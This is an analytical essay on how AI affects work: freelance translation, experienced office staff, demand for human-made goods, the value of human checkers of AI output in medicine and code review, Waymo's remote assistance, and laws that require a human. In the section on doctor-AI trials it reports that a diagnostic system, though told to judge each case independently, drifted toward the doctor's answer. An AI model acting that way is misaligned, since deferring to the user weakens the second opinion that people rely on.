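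These figures can't separate the effect of AI from a general slump on the platform, because postings fell in 11 of Vollna's 12 categories and the whole market shrank by 19.1% in the first half of 2026. A more careful study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA estimates that demand in Upwork's most exposed categories fell by about 7%. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they followed 49,610 freelancers through 2.3 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Freelancers' education, experience and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and their hourly rate became a better one. Clients seem to have cared less about who did the work once AI could help anyone do it adequately.

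Much of the remaining translation work is post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft for a lower rate per word. For example, a translator who earns 10 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day makes $250. If post-editing pays 5 cents a word, they have to correct 5,000 words a day to earn the same, and clients have to send them twice as much text. A translator's income can therefore fall even if they work much faster.

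Translation differs from radiology mainly in who can use the machine. A patient can't order a CT scan and treat themselves based on an AI's reading, so cheaper readings bring more people to the hospital. But anyone can paste a letter into a chatbot instead of contacting a translator, just as customers with banking apps stopped visiting tellers. This affects small projects first. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, which Huxiu says are often for simple work such as translating ordinary documents.

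Some freelance work is growing. Contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, but the average income from each fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. These findings are consistent if AI projects pay more than other projects but less than they used to. The new work does not necessarily go to people who lost work. Entry-level projects fell from almost 15% of Upwork's postings in 2024 to under 9% in 2025, and nearly half of the new AI-related projects in IT and networking are listed for experts.

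The translators who are holding up mostly do work that AI can't yet do to the client's standard, or that clients don't trust it to do. Growing demand for translation has not protected the others, because customers can get the extra translation without them.

### Why are experienced office workers holding up?

Experienced workers in exposed jobs are harder to classify because two of the three explanations fit them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from books and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Young workers have mostly codified knowledge. If this is right, experienced workers are safe until AI acquires tacit knowledge, and the Epoch tests suggest that AI's judgment is still weak.

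Slow adoption would produce the same gap between young and old workers. Leaving a vacancy unfilled is easier than dismissing someone who knows the firm, so companies would hire fewer beginners before they cut experienced staff, even if AI could do both jobs equally well. Employment of older workers would fall later, as they retired or left and companies did not replace them. Farm horses declined in the same way in the 1920s, when the number of working animals fell slowly although breeders had already cut the number of colts.

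Tracking experienced people who change employers would help tell these explanations apart. If a 45-year-old accountant who loses their job can find a similar one at similar pay, firms still need that accountant's knowledge. If only those who stay with their employer are doing well, their jobs may disappear when they leave. Base pay doesn't help much yet, because firms in the ADP data have adjusted hiring but hardly changed pay.

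## Will people pay for work because a human does it?

Demand for experienced office workers may last only until AI improves or firms make fuller use of it. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks much of the work that lasts will be work that buyers value because a person does it. He calls this the relational sector. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it consists of human-intrinsic goods, and he includes far more than live concerts.

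In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that cheap AI production makes people richer, because their money buys more, and that richer people spend a larger part of their money on things whose value depends on the person providing them. He has in mind teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, hotel staff and clergy as well as artists. He estimates that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He claims only that labor's share of income will stay substantial, not that it will rise or even hold steady. He is less hopeful about poorer countries that live by making standard goods for rich ones.

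### Do richer people buy more human work?

About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the money they no longer needed for food on other things, and workers moved to the industries that supplied them. Such a shift could happen because people are richer (an income effect) or because relative prices have changed (a price effect).

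*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates the size of income and price effects from data on 39 countries since the Second World War. Income effects account for over 73% of the movement of workers between farming, manufacturing and services that its model predicts. (Albrecht's argument about services draws on this research, and both he and Imas give the figure as over 75%.) The paper's household surveys from the United States and India also show no sign that the taste for services levels off as people get richer. The split between income and price effects depends on the model, though. Comin and colleagues note that Timo Boppart, using a different one, found that the two mattered about equally.

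The bigger weakness for Imas's argument is that "services" is a very broad category. It includes nursing, but also streaming subscriptions and cloud storage, which Albrecht lists as purchases with almost no human labor in them. The study's data, like his own figures on services, come from before machines could do much of this work, so they can't show whether richer households wanted a person to do the work or only wanted it done.

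Spending by today's rich is more relevant. In a 2022 US government survey, the top fifth of households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth. The ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education, which Imas counts as strongly relational. But a restaurant meal also saves the diner from cooking, and a robot kitchen could do that too.

Imas cites Starbucks as a company that went back to human work. The chain increasingly automated its coffee making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said customers were staying longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats, though ceramic cups and better seats don't need a barista.

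### What buyers do when they know who made it

Imas and Madarász (2024) found in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* that people offer more for a good when the experimenters bar others from buying it. Willingness to pay roughly doubled in some of the experiments, even though the product was identical and the buyers were anonymous, so they couldn't show it off.

In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas asked people to bid on physical art prints. The descriptions varied in how much AI had contributed and in whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Bidders valued human-made prints 44% more when they were the only copy, and AI-generated prints 21% more. Imas concludes that any AI involvement makes a work feel reproducible, even when the seller promises there is only one copy.

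These percentages measure how much exclusivity adds to the price, not how much extra people will pay because a human made something. Suppose a human-made print and an AI print each sell for $100 when there are many copies. If there were only one copy of each, the human's would sell for $144 and the AI's for $121, so the human's would be worth 19% more. But if buyers preferred the AI picture and paid $120 for one of many copies, a single copy would sell for about $145, and the human artist's advantage would be gone.

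Imas doesn't give the number of bidders or say who they were, so it is hard to know how precise the two figures are. Art is also the most favorable case, since people often buy a picture partly for its maker. He extends the result to nurses and teachers, but exclusivity can't be what protects their jobs, because a patient would want a nurse's attention just as much if every other patient had a nurse too.

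In other experiments, consumers showed a much weaker preference for human work. In *Creative destruction* (2026), people and an AI system designed games, and consumers put a price on each. Consumers who didn't know who had designed the games valued the AI's 6.8 cents higher, and those who did know valued them 6.0 cents higher. The 0.8-cent gap is well within chance. Telling consumers that the human designer would receive the money made no difference either. A cheap game by a stranger is close to an ordinary commodity, so this result doesn't contradict the one about prints. But it suggests that knowing a human made something isn't enough to make people pay more for it.

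People who want human work may also pay for AI work that they mistake for it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyzes an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell AI-generated pictures from well-regarded human ones. The two pictures most often named as favorites were both made by AI, and even the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art picked AI-made favorites. People who loved an AI picture tended to think a human had made it. Their preference for human art may be sincere, but sellers can profit from it by passing AI art off as human unless buyers have labels they can trust. Baristas and singers on a stage don't have this problem, because customers can see them.

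Surveys may overstate the preference for human work. *Struggle Premium* (2026) found that 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human. But they didn't have to spend any money when they answered, and they may have been picturing a favorite musician rather than the anonymous designer of a game.

### Therapists, doctors, musicians and companions

None of these experiments tested therapy, medicine or friendship. In those fields, demand for human workers probably depends on whether customers want the person or only what the person can do for them.

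The public first saw practical photographs in 1839. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas describes how photography took over the job of recording what people looked like, and how painters responded with Impressionism and the movements that came after it. He tells this as a hopeful story, and it was one for painting as an art. But many portrait painters lost their livelihoods, because their customers had wanted a likeness and the camera made one for less.

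Doctors may be in a similar position. Most patients want to get well, and if an AI system diagnosed them more accurately, those who insisted on a human would pay more and be less likely to get well. The preference for a human doctor will therefore probably be weakest where accuracy matters most. It may last where patients want comfort or someone to talk through a hard decision with.

Therapists have both kinds of customer. Some clients want to sleep better or stop panicking, and they have little reason to keep paying a person if software works as well. Others want another human being to know what happened to them. A machine could have an advantage with clients who are ashamed of what they have to say. *Human or Robot?* (2025), which studies customers' actual choices between human and robot parcel delivery, lists privacy concerns, perceived risk and trust among the influences on those choices.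 If people care about privacy when they receive a parcel, they probably care more about it in therapy.

Recordings already let people buy music without the musician being there. They compete mostly on how they sound, so AI can compete with them directly. At a concert, fans also get to see the singer, and Imas points out that they have paid thousands of dollars for a Taylor Swift ticket although they could hear the same songs at home for almost nothing. Fans' willingness to pay to see a performer doesn't protect session players or composers of background music.

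Companionship looks like the safest kind of work for humans, because its purpose is another person's company, but humans have less of an advantage over machines as paid companions than as friends. Part of what makes a friend's company valuable is that the friend chose to be there, and a paid companion can't offer that any more than a machine can.

### How a mild taste could be enough

Philip Trammell, whose work on wages under full automation appeared earlier, takes up the long-run question in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with the best case for labor. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

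10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and *L* is the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only one, so nobody in this economy needs human work or cares about it very much.

Buyers pay for a good in proportion to how much satisfaction one more unit adds. With five units of machine goods, one more adds 0.067, so all five are worth about 0.34. With one unit of human work per person, a little more adds satisfaction at a rate of 0.37 per unit, so the whole unit is worth 0.37. People therefore spend 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.34), or 52%, of their money on human work. The table repeats the calculation as machine goods become more plentiful and human work stays at one unit.

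| Machine goods per person | Satisfaction from one more unit of them | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 52% |
| 8 | 0.0034 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 99% |

Once people have plenty of machine goods, each doubling of the quantity cuts the price by more than half, so total spending on them falls. Almost all income then goes to people who sing, play sport or otherwise provide something that has to come from a human.

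Human work is also a luxury in this economy. When there are five units of machine goods, a person with less than about 38% of the average budget buys no human work, while a very rich person spends about five sixths of their budget on it.

Trammell thinks standard growth models underrate this possibility. Most of them treat everything the economy makes as a single "output" that people can either consume or turn into machines. Human work can then keep its value only if a shortage of it also limits how fast machines are built, which is hard to believe once robots build robots. If a model separates consumer goods from machines, machines can multiply without human help while people still want human singers.

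### Why Trammell expects the share to fall anyway

The table assumes that only human work stays scarce, but natural beaches, minerals, historical artifacts and clear flight paths for private jets will stay scarce too, and rich people could spend their money on those. Neither these things nor work valued for being human gets a large share of spending today. Mining is 1.2% of US output. Arts, entertainment and recreation together are 1.1%, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6%.

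People also buy some things to get ahead of someone else, such as weapons, advertising and lawyers. If both sides in a lawsuit double their AI lawyers, neither is better off, but either would be worse off if it alone cut back. Doubling the supply may then only halve the price, so spending on these goods wouldn't shrink. That would keep labor's share of income below 100%, but wouldn't push it to zero. In a war that the bigger spender always wins, military spending could keep taking a larger share of income.

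Some people may never get enough of certain goods that machines produce. Examples in the Forethought essay include extra years of life and, for some philanthropists, creating as many happy artificial minds as possible. Competition for status could also move away from human work. A billionaire can show off with a large staff or with a rocket company, but the rocket company may also make its owner richer. Wealth would then gradually shift to people who prefer to compete by investing.

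Time is a more ordinary obstacle. Someone who listens to a human singer can't spend the same hour on something else, so even a free concert has a cost. Trammell changes his formula to

(1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + *L*,

where *L* is now the fraction of a person's time that they spend on human-provided experiences and *N* is the quality of what machines offer. An hour with people is worth 1. If *N* is 1.5 and *K* is 2, an hour with machines is worth about 1.3, and the person chooses no human company even at a price of zero. Trammell expects something like this with taxis. Many people already prefer a Waymo to an Uber, and he thinks rich people who do wouldn't take the Uber if it were free.

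Time also limits how many people the rich could employ. As Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune, Imas takes seriously a scenario in which owners of capital already have all they want and displaced workers can't afford to buy anything. Imas answers that people never stop wanting what others can't have, so the owners would keep spending on human work. But suppose 1% of people own all the machines, and each owner has five people attending to them for all 16 waking hours. That is 80 hours of work a day, or ten people on eight-hour shifts, so the owners would employ only 10% of the population. Handmade goods could employ more, since a tailor can spend weeks on a suit that somebody wears for an evening. Still, the relational sector would have far more customers if ownership, or the income from it, were spread widely.

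Trammell's strongest argument is that people keep inventing new things to want. People still spend almost none of their extra money on songs, because they invented cars and smartphones. Yet an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all their extra money on songs. In the table's economy, suppose machine goods grow tenfold and new inventions raise the most satisfaction they can offer from 10 units to 100. One more unit of machine goods then adds as much satisfaction as it did at the start, and the labor share falls from 9% to 1% instead of rising to 99%.

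He makes the same point with soft drinks. Original Coca-Cola had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth now, although the company controls its supply and many drinkers love the brand. Rivals brought out hundreds of other drinks, and each took a few of Coca-Cola's customers.

Recent history also counts against a rising labor share. Both men cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who finds that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. That should have raised the labor share as the country grew richer, but the share fell because technology expanded the uses of machines faster than spending shifted toward these goods.

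Imas replies that he is asking where spending and jobs go as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, which is a different question. He also suggests looking at billionaires, who could afford anything and buy handmade clothes and original art. Trammell answered below the essay that the rich have probably spent more on human services than the poor since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people then, yet the share they spend on human performers is close to zero. Using today's billionaires to predict the future is, he wrote, like using someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England to predict what an American on $40,000 buys now.

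Trammell is right about the billionaires, because nobody can yet buy the machine goods that will compete for their money. Imas's best reply is that performers are a tiny part of his category, and that care and teaching have grown enormously. But widening the category brings in more work that people buy mainly for its results. Hospitals and schools may have grown because patients and parents value human contact, or because no machine could nurse or teach, and AI is the first technology that could show which explanation is right.

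### A floor of 4.5%

Albrecht tries to put a number on the worst case. Suppose AI takes over 85% of spending and removes all human labor from it. The other 15% goes to things like elder care, surgery and live performance, and at least 30% of what people pay for them goes to workers. The labor share is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%.

The arithmetic is right, but both inputs are assumptions, so the result is a floor only if both hold. Trammell's arguments give reasons to expect the 15% to shrink. If it fell to 2%, the floor would be 0.6%, about what wages in US arts, entertainment and recreation come to today. The 30% could also fall. Audiences care who is singing, but few care who drove the truck or hung the lights, so machines could take over much of the work behind a concert.

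A 4.5% labor share could still support good pay. The US labor share is now about 53%, so average pay would match today's if output per worker were about 12 times as high. Most workers would earn much less than that average if most of the money went to a few people.

### Chess

Chess shows how people can keep paying for human work after machines do it better. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the best programs have since become far stronger than any person. Almost three decades later, people still spend more in total on watching humans play than on watching machines, according to the Forethought essay. Few other kinds of work have passed such a direct test, though people also still watch horses race although machines are faster.

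But that audience can support only a few players, however strongly it prefers humans, because any number of people can watch the same game. Suppose a million fans each spend $50 a year to follow the 20 best players. Each of the 20 receives $2.5 million, and the 21st, who is almost as good, receives nothing. If the audience doubles, the 20 players earn twice as much and the 21st still receives nothing.

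By contrast, a nurse can sit with only one patient at a time, so doubling the number of patients who want company doubles the number of nurses needed. Care, teaching and hospitality could therefore employ millions of people, as long as customers still want a human there.

But anyone who lost an office job could offer to be that human, so competition would hold down pay, as it did for the handloom weavers. Top chess players don't face that problem, because hardly anyone can play at their level.

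## Does a human checker still add value when the machine is better?

Oversight roles last only while a person's check is worth more than it costs, whether or not anyone prefers a human. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking to become the scarcest work in the economy, because machines will produce far more than people can verify. But scarce work may employ few people, and in experiments, people overseeing a better machine often get worse results than the machine would alone.

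### Cheap work and expensive checks

Catalini and colleagues give each task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as compute grows and as developers gather more data about how people do it. The cost of verifying the result is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long a mistake takes to show, and *S* is the checker's experience. A programmer knows within seconds whether code runs, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was worth buying. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can often spot a bad decision before it fails.

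A firm automates a task if the machine costs less than a person. The firm checks the result if verifying it costs less than the most it would pay to avoid a mistake. These two choices create four regimes.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone, such as short pieces of code | Runaway risk zone, such as advice on long-term strategy |
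| Person is cheaper than a machine | Human artisan zone, such as fixing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone, such as bringing up a child |

Oversight roles exist only in the safe industrial zone, where a firm uses the machine and also pays somebody to check it. More compute lets firms use machines for more tasks. If people lose experience, checking becomes more expensive and tasks move out of this zone.

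In the runaway risk zone, firms use the machine without having a person check its work. This can be profitable because the savings are immediate, while the harm comes later or falls on someone else. Catalini and colleagues fear an economy full of work that scores well on every measure but does little good. They disagree with Restrepo's claim that growth won't need human work.

Catalini and colleagues show why society would need human checkers, but not that firms would employ them. Human checking also survives in their argument partly by definition, because once a machine can do a check, such as running a test on a piece of code, they count it as ordinary automated work. People therefore always do whatever checking is left, however little that is.

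### Where checkers come from

Catalini and colleagues call human checking unstable because using it wears it out. People learn to judge work by doing it, and AI takes over the routine work that beginners learn from. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In the simple version of their model, experience settles at

*S* = (time spent working + time spent practicing) / *d*,

where *d* is the fraction of experience that people lose each year. Suppose people spend 60% of their time doing the work and 10% practicing, and lose a tenth of their experience a year. *S* settles at 7. If AI leaves them only 10% of their time for the work itself, *S* falls to 2, and at the same wage each check costs three and a half times as much.

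Firms could instead pay people to practice on simulated cases. To get *S* back to 7, they would have to spend 60% of their time on this practice, which produces nothing to sell, so a competitor who skipped it would have lower costs. And if a task can be simulated perfectly, a machine can learn it from the simulation too.

Experts also help train their replacements, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". Each time a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by an AI system, the correction becomes a training example for the next version. A lawyer who refuses this work loses the fee to one who accepts it, so refusing rarely protects the profession.

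The fall in employment among young workers in exposed jobs fits the Missing Junior Loop, but it is a measure of hiring, not skill. Some evidence suggests that even experienced people lose skill when they rely on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients. A few months after, when the same clinics examined some patients without AI, the rate was 22.4%. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the study can't prove that the doctors' skill declined. If it did, doctors who had done thousands of examinations lost skill within months.

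### When a check helps

A checker can correct a machine's mistake but can also spoil a right answer. Suppose a machine is right in a fraction *a* of cases. The checker corrects a fraction *c* of its mistakes and wrongly changes a fraction *f* of its right answers. The check improves the results only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *f*.

The table applies this to a checker who corrects half of the machine's mistakes. Each check takes six minutes and costs $4.

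| Machine's accuracy | Mistakes per 1,000 cases | Mistakes corrected | Share of right answers the checker can spoil before doing net harm | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 125 | 17% | $32 |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% | $80 |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% | $800 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05% | $8,000 |

The checker's skill is the same in every row. As the machine improves, each correction costs more and the checker has to be more careful about overruling it. It is worth paying $800 to correct a cancer diagnosis, but not a restaurant recommendation.

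The largest body of evidence on this comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, pairs of a person and an AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. The pairs did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations, when the AI was the stronger of the two. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pairs 69%. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the pairs 90%. Vaccaro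 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Showing people the AI's confidence or its reasons made no detectable difference to how well human-AI pairs performed. The pairs did better at creating something, such as a text or an image, than at choosing between options, though their gain over the better partner working alone on creation tasks could be due to chance. In over 95% of the comparisons, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the machine in advance, which might work better.

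### Doctors with AI and AI alone

The AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than today's. The best newer evidence comes from medicine, where several trials have compared doctors using a language model with the model alone.

In a 2024 trial covered by the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, with or without GPT-4. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025). Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues tested GPT-5 on complex kidney cases, mostly with kidney specialists (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026). Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues gave medical students GPT-4o and three cases of joint and immune disease (*Large language models enhance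 diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 2026).

| Trial | Participants | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 doctors | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 clinicians | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Roemer and colleagues | 68 students | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |

The trials score answers differently, so only the numbers within a row are comparable. AI helped people in every trial, though the gain in Goh's could be chance. In the three trials with doctors, the AI alone scored highest, but its lead in Everett and colleagues' trial could also be chance. Their abstract gives the AI's score as 90% instead of 87%.

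In the kidney trial, doctors answered first and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right. The doctors switched to a right answer in 85 of them and stayed wrong in the other 93. Bad suggestions turned only one of 69 right answers wrong. The doctors' problem was recognizing a right answer when they saw one, which a checker must be able to do.

In other studies, people trusted the AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong AI suggestions cut the share of scans that radiologists read correctly from about 80% to between 20% and 46%. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical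 Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors corrected 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes.

The person can also influence the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggest that it still drifted toward the doctor's answer, which would make it less useful as a second opinion.

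Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on choosing treatments, which involves more judgment than naming a disease and so might leave doctors more to add. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. But doctors using GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes.

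The students are the exception, but they beat GPT-4o by only six answers out of 102, and only because of one case. In that case, a 20-year-old woman had rheumatoid arthritis, and GPT-4o usually diagnosed a form of arthritis that begins in childhood. It was right only 6 times out of 34, while the students who used it were right 18 times. Two of them asked it about the age limit for the childhood disease and kept their own diagnosis. In the other two cases GPT-4o was right 67 times out of 68, and the students who used it only 61 times. As in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments, people improved the results where they were better than the machine at the task and worsened them where they were not. Even in the arthritis case, the students did worse after consulting GPT-4o, with 73.5% giving the right diagnosis before and only 52.9% afterwards.

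These trials probably understate what a doctor adds in a hospital. The written cases give the doctor and the AI the same facts, so they test only whether a second judgment helps. A doctor who examines the patient may notice something nobody wrote down, and a checker with extra facts can improve on a machine with better judgment. This advantage shrinks as machines gain access to more records, cameras and sensors.

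The evidence from real hospitals is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracks nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to find blood clots in the lungs, over more than 100,000 scans. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients were no more likely to die. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as carefully. When they diagnosed a clot the AI had not flagged, 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. Some of those diagnoses were probably wrong, although treatment can also dissolve a clot within a month.

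### Human and engine against engine

In chess, adding a human checker to a computer once gave an advantage, but that advantage has since disappeared. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament let people enter with any combination of humans and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who also used engines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who used a computer well could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used a computer badly.

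The amateurs were good at running several engines and deciding which one to believe when the engines disagreed, though they were no better at chess than the engines themselves. This worked because the engines still had weaknesses a person could learn, such as misjudging slow plans whose benefits came later than the engines could calculate.

Engines then lost most of those weaknesses, especially after developers built neural networks into them in the late 2010s. Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move and may use any engine, yet nearly every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. This suggests that human judgment now adds little to an engine, since otherwise the better players should win some of these games. The draws may also mean that perfect play leads to a draw, in which case neither a person nor a stronger engine could do better.

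A human checker at work can have information that the machine lacks. This can't happen in chess, because both players see the whole board and the rules never change. A manager, for example, may know that a client is about to go bankrupt, or that the boss meant something other than what the brief asked for. Human checkers should therefore last longest in work where the important facts are not in the machine's records.

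### Machines that check machines

Some checks need almost no human judgment. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification" and give mathematical proofs as one example. A mathematician or an AI system can write each step of a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker, such as Lean, then tests whether every step follows from the rules. The test is the same regardless of who wrote the proof or how hard it was to find. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement may be half a page long when the proof runs to hundreds of pages.

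Software tests also check work automatically, but they prove less than a proof checker does. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers, so they can miss mistakes that their author did not think of. Most work, such as a legal argument or a marketing plan, has no proof checker and few useful tests. Firms can still ask another AI system to review such work.

AI reviewers are cheap, but Catalini and colleagues warn that they may share the blind spots of the system they review. Suppose a machine makes 100 mistakes, and an AI reviewer can't detect half of them because it learned from the same data. If it catches 90% of the rest, it misses 55 in total. A person who catches half of all mistakes, whatever their kind, misses 50, and so is slightly more useful despite being much worse at finding the mistakes the AI reviewer can detect. Using both leaves about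 28 mistakes. If the AI reviewer can detect all but a tenth of the mistakes, it misses only 19, and adding the person catches nine or ten of those.

The overly generous AI judge in the Remote Labor Index may have had blind spots like these. AI systems from different developers might share fewer of them, which would reduce the person's advantage even if no AI reviewer improved.

Firms are not waiting for AI reviewers to be perfect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that another developer normally reviews. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it labeled about 90% of them as written by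 AI. It had only 1.5 times as many human reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment by a reviewing person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Late in the period, the company began to let AI approve some changes without a person. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses problems that build up slowly, such as security holes and code that nobody understands. The company may have found that much of its human reviewing was unnecessary, or it may have moved into Catalini and colleagues' runaway risk zone, and its figures are consistent with both.

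Software that AI developers publish openly shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organizations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and this rate held steady from 2024. For "fleet operators", who apparently run many AI agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. The rate for similar contributors was already only about 50% in early 2024, so AI explains only part of the difference.

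### How many checkers would there be?

The number of checkers that an economy needs is

machine output / output per checker.

Jobs in checking grow only if machine output grows faster than the amount each person can check. At the company in He and colleagues' study, output tripled while the load per reviewer doubled. People reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, though a smaller share of the total. But this created no new occupation, because developers did the reviewing alongside their other work.

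Output per checker can rise without limit if firms check only a sample. Suppose 1% of the documents that an AI system writes contain a mistake. To measure that rate to within 0.2 percentage points, a checker has to read about 9,500 documents, whether the system writes a million or a billion. At six minutes each, that is about half a year's work for one person. A firm needs more checkers as output grows only if it wants to find and fix every mistake.

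Machines can also request human help when they need it, as driverless taxis do. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any moment and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance*. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. The agents advise a car in a confusing situation but do not steer it. Only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

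Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 294 full-time jobs of 40 hours a week. The cars drove more than four million miles a week. If they averaged 20 miles an hour, human drivers would have needed 200,000 hours, or 5,000 full-time jobs. So there is about one remote job for every 17 driving jobs. This doesn't count the people who clean, charge and repair the cars, though any taxi fleet would need some of them.

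For remote assistance to employ 5,000 people at this ratio, Waymo would need about 51,000 cars, which would do the work of 85,000 drivers. The ratio will probably change, because developers can learn from every situation that confuses a car. If each agent came to cover 430 cars instead of 43, employing 5,000 people would require a fleet of more than half a million.

Remote jobs can also be based far from the cars. Two of Waymo's four assistance centers are in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate the industry's remote assistance, partly because some agents work overseas, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

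Regulation can affect the number of human operators needed more than technology does. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. Under the old ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 1,000 operators on duty at all times, or 4,200 full-time jobs, almost as many as driving the cars by hand.

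## Can laws that require a human keep jobs in place?

China's old ratio for remote operators kept people in jobs that the technology had made unnecessary. American unions and legislators have done the same for decades at a time, usually by arguing that a person made the work safer. How long these rules lasted depended less on the safety argument than on who paid for them and whether customers could go elsewhere.

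### Firemen on diesel locomotives

A locomotive fireman fed and tended the fire in a steam locomotive. Diesel engines have no fire to tend, but in 1937 the firemen's union and most US railroads signed an agreement that put a fireman on nearly every diesel. It cost the railroads little at the time. They had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, according to Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), a panel that President Reagan appointed to investigate a later dispute. Six of the nine railroads that negotiated the agreement owned no diesels. The other three ran electric commuter trains, which the agreement exempted.

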